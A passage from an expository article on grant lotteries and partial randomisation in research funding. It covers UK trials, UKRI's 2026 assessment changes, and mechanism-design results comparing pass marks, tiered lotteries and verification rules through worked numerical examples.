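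The draw did not save the reviewers time. Four of the seven said they had spent as long as they would have under the old system, and the other three were not sure. The office that ran the scheme did find it easier to run. It needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, and all of them finished their work, whereas the year before three reviewers had left 15 reviews undone. Davies and Ingram think working in pairs may explain this better than the draw.

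Leeds also planned to check the winners' gender, ethnicity, disability and career stage, and to repeat the draw if it had favoured a privileged group by chance. It did not need to repeat the draw. But if organisers can repeat a draw because they dislike the result, the applications in it no longer all have the same chance, and applicants can't work out their odds.

### The official view in Britain

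The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding science, ran simulations and trials of partial randomisation during its first year. In *A year in metascience (2025)*, the unit concludes that the evidence so far is insufficient to call the method "highly impactful and effective", but it does not say that draws do harm.

In *Metascience comes of age*, written for the news site Wonkhe, Coe summarises the unit's reasons. Deciding where the draw should begin and end itself takes work and judgement. If a panel can rank two applications, even by only 0.2 of a mark, there may be a real difference between them. A funder that ignores a gap of 0.2 would have to explain why it doesn't ignore a gap of one mark.

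The Swiss method partly answers this objection, because the width of each range depends on how much the reviewers disagreed, so a gap of 0.2 can be meaningful in one panel and not in another. But someone still has to choose between a 50% and a 95% range. Goldberg and colleagues' proof adds to the objection, since a funder that believes the 0.2 gap is even slightly informative will do better on average by choosing the better-scored proposal.

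The unit was more enthusiastic about distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Its trial of the method shortened the process by about three months. Agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Having more reviewers makes the ranks more certain, so a funder using the Swiss method would have fewer proposals to draw among. Applicants may be harder to convince, as Coe reports that 66% of those surveyed strongly disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their own application.

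In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to its assessment, to take effect from October:

- It will work with universities to limit applications to schemes where it expects very many.
- It will concentrate its funding for government priorities on larger and longer grants.
- Programme directors will choose the assessment method that suits each call.
- Applicants for higher-risk awards may have to attend an interview.
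- More schemes will use distributed peer review.
- UKRI staff will try rejecting some applications before any expert review.
- UKRI will test scores that weight several criteria, such as excellence and the aims of the scheme.
- It will compare what AI tools would have concluded about past applications with the decisions it made.

UKRI's reasons include generative AI, heavy demand and a target of halving processing times by 2031. If applicants can use AI to produce a polished text in an afternoon, reviewers learn less about the idea from how polished the writing is, and interviewers can test whether the applicant understands the project.

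None of the eight measures is a lottery. Programme directors could presumably still use one, but UKRI prefers to handle large numbers of applications by receiving fewer, rejecting some early and finding more reviewers. Several of these measures also affect how much work applicants do. Limits on applications lead to more internal contests like those for NERC's scheme. Early rejection by staff saves reviewers' time but not applicants', unless UKRI asks for a short outline first.

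### Effort remains unmeasured

None of this research measured how long applicants spent preparing. Heyard and colleagues studied the accuracy of rankings, and UKRI studied who applied and who won. Feliciani and colleagues and the designers of MERIT took the proposals as given. Davies and Ingram report answers about the decision to apply and time spent reviewing, but not time spent writing. The theory suggests that a middle band should save applicants some preparation, as Gross and Bergstrom found in their model, but neither the Swiss nor the British scheme has tested this.

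The Swiss draw would be a poor place to look for an effect on effort. It involves only 3% or 4% of project grant proposals, and almost every applicant knows that a ranking will decide the case, so the draw is unlikely to change how anyone works. NERC's band probably involved more applicants, but NERC changed the scheme's scoring and merged two kinds of grant when it introduced the draw, so the draw's effect would be hard to isolate.

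A proper test would randomly assign applicants to a ranking or a draw and compare how long they spend preparing. Preparation time varies greatly between people. If its standard deviation is as large as its average, a funder would need about 1,570 applicants under each rule to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in average time. That is more than twice as many as applied to Pushing the Frontiers in two years. Detecting a 50% fall would take only about 63 applicants under each rule. A single round could therefore show whether a draw greatly reduces preparation time, but it could not detect a small reduction.

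AI tools make it harder to measure applicants' effort. Someone who drafts with a language model may report far fewer hours under any selection rule, so a change in hours after a funder introduced a draw would now be weak evidence of the draw's effect. Total hours also don't show whether the applicant gave up a pilot study or a fifth round of editing, so a useful study would have to ask about pilot studies and editing separately.

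## What selection rule is best when applicants respond to it?

The Swiss and British schemes hold a draw for the middle group, and whether that is a good place for one depends on how applicants respond. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that works out which of all possible selection rules best serves the funder's aim, given the applicants' options.

Four results from this field reach different conclusions about lotteries, mainly because they make different assumptions about what applicants can do. Applicants may be able to improve their projects, fake merit, show merit only by bearing a burden, or only make claims that the funder can check. In all four, the funder cannot sell awards.

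### How a random middle changes effort

Suppose three applicants have projects that would score 75, 65 and 45 points as they stand. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and an award is worth 20 units of effort to each applicant. The funder can set a pass mark of 70, or it can run a tiered lottery in which projects scoring 80 or more win outright and those scoring at least 50 but less than 80 have a 50% chance of winning.

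| Starting score | Improvement, pass mark | Result | Improvement, tiered lottery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | Wins at 75 | 5 | Wins at 80 |
| 65 | 5 | Wins at 70 | 0 | 50% chance at 65 |
| 45 | 0 | Loses | 5 | 50% chance at 50 |

With the pass mark, the middle applicant puts in 5 points of effort to win an award worth 20. The strongest makes no effort because she already passes, and the weakest makes none because she would need 25 points, more than the award is worth. Under the tiered lottery, the strongest would be in a draw worth 10 on average, so she puts in 5 points to make the award certain. The weakest puts in 5 points to get into the draw. The middle applicant stops trying because she is already in the draw, and the 15 points she needs to win outright would add only 10 to her expected prize.

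Total effort rises from 5 to 10, and both rules fund two projects on average. But the average score of a funded project falls from 72.5 to 68.75, because projects with 65 and 50 points now share an award that used to go to a project with 70.

As in Carnehl and colleagues' model, total effort can rise or fall depending on where the applicants start. If they started at 61, 65 and 69, they would make 15 points of effort in total under the pass mark and none under the tiered lottery. If the middle applicant of the original three started at 71, the three would make no effort under the pass mark and 19 points in total under the tiered lottery.

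### When effort improves the project

Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, prove that under certain conditions no random rule does better than a pass mark. In their model, the funder announces a rule and applicants then improve their projects, with effort that grows with the square of the improvement. The funder sees the final quality exactly. It wants the funded projects to exceed its own standard, the quality below which it would rather not fund a project, by as much as possible in total.

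Every applicant would improve by up to some distance *r* in return for a guaranteed award. If the funder sets a pass mark, everyone who starts within *r* below it improves just enough to reach it. Everyone else does nothing, because they already pass or are too far below the mark.

The best pass mark is above the funder's own standard. The funder commits itself to rejecting some projects that it would be willing to fund, because the threat makes people improve. Raising the mark a little has two effects. The applicants who were working up to it go a little further, and those who were only just willing to try give up. If *m* is the height of the pass mark above the standard, the two effects balance when

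*m* = [*F*(*m*) − *F*(*m* − *r*)] / *f*(*m* − *r*).

Here *F* is the share of applicants who start at or below a given quality, also measured from the standard, and *f* is the density of applicants at that quality. The numerator measures how many applicants improve, and the denominator measures how many are on the verge of giving up.

For example, suppose the standard is 50 points, *r* is 20 points, and the number of applicants halves with every 10-point rise in starting quality. The formula gives a pass mark of about 61, which people who start at 41 or more will work to reach. The funder makes fewer than half as many awards as it would with a pass mark of 50, but the total by which funded projects exceed the standard is almost 90% higher.

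A random rule can motivate applicants who are already above the pass mark, which a fixed mark cannot. But it also rejects some people who have improved, and it discourages some at the bottom who would have worked to reach a fixed mark. Augias and Perez-Richet show that these losses always outweigh the gain if high starting quality is rarer than low starting quality over the range that matters. For example, a pass mark of 84 gets more effort from the three applicants than a draw does, because the strongest improves by 9 points and the middle one by 19 to reach it, and both win.

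The exact condition is that the density of starting quality must not increase with quality anywhere above the point *r* below the funder's standard. If starting quality follows a symmetric bell curve, the standard must be at least *r* above the most common quality, so at most half of the applicants could reach it. New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which pass 22% of applications, could meet this condition. The British Academy's small grants, which pass about 60%, probably don't. The theorem doesn't cover a scheme like the Academy's, but that doesn't mean a draw would be better there.

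The result holds in several variations. If there are too few awards for everyone who deserves one, the funder should still use a pass mark, but a higher one. It should set a lower mark if it also cares about the burden on applicants, or if improvement becomes harder.

After applications arrive, the funder will be tempted to fund good projects that fall just short of the standard, and applicants who expect this won't work as hard. Augias and Perez-Richet show that the funder can avoid this problem by leaving the assessment to an intermediary that has the same aims and reports only whether each project passed. A review panel could be the intermediary, provided that it didn't tell the funder its scores.

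The guaranteed place for Dutch pupils with an average of 8 fits this model more closely than any grant scheme does. Pupils knew the line in advance, the average was a fairly exact number, and working to raise it meant learning something. Among the 1996 applicants, the number in each half-point grade band also fell steadily from 6.5 upwards, although these grades already reflected any extra work. Ritzen did not set the line lower because of the pressure on pupils, which a funder that cares only about the quality of the winners would ignore.

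### When applicants can fake merit

The argument for a high pass mark fails if the extra points come from better presentation. With a pass mark of 84, the funder would then pay for the same two projects, worth 75 and 65, and the applicants would have spent 28 points of effort on making them look better.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for the best rule among those that give nobody a reason to game the score. Their examples include vaccines and public housing, where an official score decides who comes first. These rules increase fairness and trust but allocate goods somewhat less accurately.

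The role of randomness is to make the success curve rise gently. If an award is worth *V* and *σ*(*s*) is the chance of winning with a score of *s*, an applicant has no reason to fake her way from *s* up to *s*′ as long as

*V*·[*σ*(*s*′) − *σ*(*s*)] ≤ the cost of faking the difference.

If an award is worth 20 and each faked point of score costs 1, the chance of winning can rise by at most 5 percentage points per point without making faking worthwhile. The chance therefore takes at least 20 points to rise from zero to certainty, and everyone who scores in between enters a draw. The funder needs this draw even if it can see the scores perfectly, because a sharp cutoff would make faking worthwhile.

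The gentle slope leads to mistakes. Suppose the funder wants to support everyone whose true score is at least 70, and lets the chance of winning rise from zero at 60 to certainty at 80. An applicant with a true score of 65 then wins a quarter of the time, and one with 75 loses a quarter of the time. A pass mark of 90 would avoid these mistakes, because exactly those with a true score of at least 70 would find it worthwhile to reach it, by faking if necessary. But an applicant with a true score of 70 would lose as much from faking as they gained from the award.

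Perez-Richet and Skreta have also studied rules that tolerate some faking. According to Augias and Perez-Richet, that work shows that the best rule can be one that leads people to fake. In both cases the possibility of faking makes the designer choose at random, which doesn't happen when people can only improve.

The next table applies four rules to the same three applicants. Each rule makes two awards on average. The last two columns give the total points of the funded projects, depending on whether the added points are real or fake.

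| Rule | Points added by the applicants who start at 75, 65 and 45 | Funded quality if the points are real | Funded quality if they are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 70 | 0, 5, 0 | 145 | 140 |
| Pass mark of 84 | 9, 19, 0 | 168 | 140 |
| Tiered lottery | 5, 0, 5 | 137.5 | 130 |
| Chance rises steadily from 0 at 45 to certainty at 65 | 0, 0, 0 | 140 | 140 |

If the points are real, the high pass mark is best for the funder. If they are fake, the steady rise selects the same two people as either pass mark would, but without wasted effort. It does so perfectly only because the gap between the second and third applicants is exactly 20 points. If someone were at 55, it would sometimes fund the wrong person.

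The tiered lottery does worst in both columns. Although it is random, it still has jumps at 50 and 80, each worth 10 to an applicant who crosses it, so people have a reason to fake in two places instead of one. A funder that wants to discourage faking should use a weighted lottery without jumps, like the one Goldberg and colleagues designed to limit the effect of a single reviewer.

If effort is partly real, the choice between the high pass mark and the steady rise again depends on Myers's condition. The high pass mark adds 28 points to the funded projects but takes 28 points' worth of effort from the applicants, so the funder should prefer it only if a point of quality is worth more to society than the effort needed to produce it.

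### When only a burden reveals merit

*What money can't buy* (Condorelli, 2012) studies the case where applicants differ in how much they value the award and can show it only by taking on a burden that benefits nobody else, such as waiting in line or filling in forms. The designer wants to maximize the total value of the awards to recipients, minus the total burden on all applicants.

The best rule depends on the hazard rate of the valuations. The hazard rate at *v* is

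*h*(*v*) = *f*(*v*) / (1 − *F*(*v*)),

where *F*(*v*) is now the share of applicants who value the award at *v* or less, and *f* is the density. It measures how many of those who value the award at *v* or more are right at *v*. The term comes from studies of survival, where it means the risk of dying at a given age among people who have reached it. If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 2% of the applicants at 50 or above are within one point of 50, and about 10% of those at 90 or above are within one point of 90. The hazard rate therefore rises. It falls if valuations have a long tail, so that someone who is known to value the award highly may well value it far more than that.

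Whatever the rule, an applicant can always pretend to value the award a little less than she does and bear the smaller burden. The rule therefore has to leave people with higher valuations a larger net gain, and this gain grows with *v* at a rate equal to the chance of winning, *W*(*v*). Averaged over all applicants, the net gain is the average of

*W*(*v*) / *h*(*v*).

This assumes that a given burden is equally hard on everyone and that someone who places no value on the award gains nothing. If the hazard rate falls, awards to people with high valuations contribute most, so the funder should give them to whoever bears the largest burden. If it rises, awards to people with low valuations contribute most, but no rule can give these people better odds than the rest, because everyone else would then bear less too. The best rule is then a lottery that ignores the burden and treats applicants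 who look alike equally. If the funder already knows that some groups value the award more on average, it should rank the groups in that order and use the lottery only among people it can't tell apart beforehand.

Chakravarty and Kaplan (2009) derive similar results, with examples, in *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments*. The table shows two applicants competing for one award. The rows for an even spread from 0 to 1 and for a long tail come from their paper, and the other two follow from the same formula.

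| Valuations | Hazard rate | Lottery: net gain | Ranking: value to the winner | Ranking: burden borne by both | Ranking: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Rises | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Even spread from 9 to 10 | Rises | 9.50 | 9.67 | 9.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponential, average 1 | Constant | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Long tail, average 2 | Falls | 2.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

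Ranking always selects the applicant who values the award more. When valuations have a long tail, this gain is large because one applicant often values the award far more than the other, who soon gives up. When valuations lie between 9 and 10, the two applicants want the award almost equally and spend nearly its whole value competing for it. Chakravarty and Kaplan prove that a lottery is best whenever a large enough part of the value is common to everyone. A fixed-size grant could well be such a case, since each winner gets the same money.

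This changes if better applicants need less effort to apply, as Gross and Bergstrom assume when they say that good ideas are easier to write up. In one of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a given signal takes less effort as the valuation rises, down to none for the highest. Ranking then gives a net gain of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the lottery.

Some of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples support mixed designs. In one, valuations have a long tail and the hazard rate falls, rises and falls again. With two applicants, the best rule is to draw lots if both have valuations between the 45th and 91st percentiles, and otherwise to give the award to the one who makes more effort. This is a tiered lottery in which the top group wins outright. They compare it to university admissions, where a few essays stand out and most are hard to tell apart.

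But this shape depends on valuations having no upper limit. If there is a highest valuation, and even an applicant with that valuation loses something by bearing the burden, their formula implies that the best rule always puts some group at the very top into a shared draw, as a threshold lottery does and a tiered lottery doesn't. In one such example, the best rule ranks the bottom quarter of applicants and draws lots among everyone above them. Its net gain is about a tenth higher than that of either a pure lottery or a full ranking.

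Neither Condorelli nor Chakravarty and Kaplan find that the best rule depends on how scarce the awards are. This seems to conflict with the argument that funders should draw lots because so few applicants can win, but a funder that considers only a pure lottery and a full ranking may find that the better of the two depends on scarcity. Chakravarty and Kaplan give an example with one award in which ranking is better for two applicants and a lottery is better for three. Neither is the best possible rule in that example, and the best rule has the same form for two applicants as for three.

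### When the funder can check claims

In the remaining result, applicants can't make an effort. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a funder with one award and several applicants who know how good their own projects are. Each applicant wants the award whatever her merit, so she would exaggerate if she could do so safely. The funder can check an applicant's claim at a cost and learn the truth.

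The best rule has a default winner and a threshold:

1. Everyone states the value of her project.
2. If no one except the default winner claims a value above the threshold, the default winner gets the award without a check.
3. Otherwise, the funder checks the highest claim, and that applicant gets the award if it is true.

In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) have the funder verify the highest claim if it is above a threshold, and otherwise allocate at random. Nobody gains by lying, because the funder checks any false claim that would win. If the applicants look alike beforehand, it makes no difference who wins when no claim is above the threshold, so the funder can choose by lot.

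With identical applicants, the funder checks claims above the value *t*\* that solves

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t*\*}) − *c*,

where *t* is the value of a project, *c* is the cost of a check and E is the average. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a check costs 8, the threshold is 40. The average project is worth 50. If the funder could replace every project below 40 with one worth exactly 40, the average would rise to 58, and the gain of 8 just pays for the check. Below that line, finding the better project costs more than it brings in.

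This kind of draw is among weak applicants, whereas the grant lotteries described earlier reject the weakest and draw lots among stronger ones. It is also rare when the threshold is low. With ten applicants and a threshold of 40, the other nine all fall short only about once in 3,800 rounds. If a check costs 32, the threshold is 80 and they all fall short 13% of the time.

Checking grant applications costs much less than that. In the four British schemes that Pollitt and colleagues studied, reviewers and panels together cost about 1.4% of the money awarded, so checking one application cost an even smaller share of an average award. If a check costs 1% of the value of an average project, the threshold is 10, and the funder would use the default only when everyone else admitted to being in the bottom tenth. In this model, then, review costs are a weak reason for a draw. If the funder would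 rather keep its money than support a poor project, the default can be to make no award, which removes the draw.

Ben-Porath and colleagues name several limits of their result. The default winner may look like a favourite, and funders might draw lots to show that they aren't biased. Applicants also have a reason to make themselves harder to check, because the funder prefers a default winner who is hard to check. That effort would be wasteful, and ordinary review doesn't reward it. Checks may also take up applicants' time, as grant paperwork does.

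Many funders learn how good a project was only after they have paid for it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses this problem when the winner of a prize faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With many applicants, the best rule resembles a threshold lottery. It draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold plus a fraction of those below it. Applicants below the threshold need some chance of winning with an honest claim, because otherwise they would lie whenever the penalty was smaller than the prize.

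### How well the assumptions fit grant applications

Research funders do not sell grants, so they meet the assumption that all four results share. The proofs also assume a fixed set of applicants, which the rise in applications to the British Academy suggests funders don't have. The steady success curve that removes faking also gives weaker applicants a small chance of success, which would bring more of them in. The proofs don't count the time these applicants would spend applying or the time reviewers would spend on them.

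The results on improvement, and the simplest version of the result on faking, also assume that the funder sees scores exactly. Grant reviewers are much less precise, which affects both conclusions. Suppose evaluation noise has a spread of 10 points. Under a pass mark, one more point of quality then raises the chance of passing by at most 4 percentage points. If an award is worth 20 and each point costs 1, the extra point returns at most 0.8, so nobody would improve or fake. The noise already makes the chance of passing rise slowly enough with the score to prevent faking, so a draw would add no protection. At these values, a pass mark gives anyone a reason to add points only if the spread is below about 8.

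Applicants in these models also know their own merit and work out the best response to the announced rule. Real applicants may know neither their merit nor the rule very well. If most people respond as little as the Explorer applicants said they did, the rule that is best in the models may not perform much better than a simpler one.

The most important untested question for a funder choosing between a high pass mark and a gentle curve is how much of a higher score comes from a better project and how much from better presentation. The American scientists' estimate of 38% covers all their preparation, not specifically the work that gains the last few points near a border. A funder could test this by giving separate panels a rough and a polished version of the same idea. If the polished version scored much higher, that would show that applicants can gain points without improving the project.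 The funder could then try criteria that are harder to polish, such as the design of the study, before choosing a lottery.

Condorelli's result depends on how the value of an award varies between applicants, which no one seems to have estimated for grants. It also assumes that the funder wants to benefit the applicants, so it suits research funding only if the projects worth most to science are also worth most to the people who propose them. A survey could ask researchers how many hours they would work for a guaranteed award. If nearly everyone gave a similar answer, the hazard rate would rise with the value of the award, and the result would favour a lottery. If a few would work far longer than the rest, it would favour ranking, at least for the part of the application that is pure burden.
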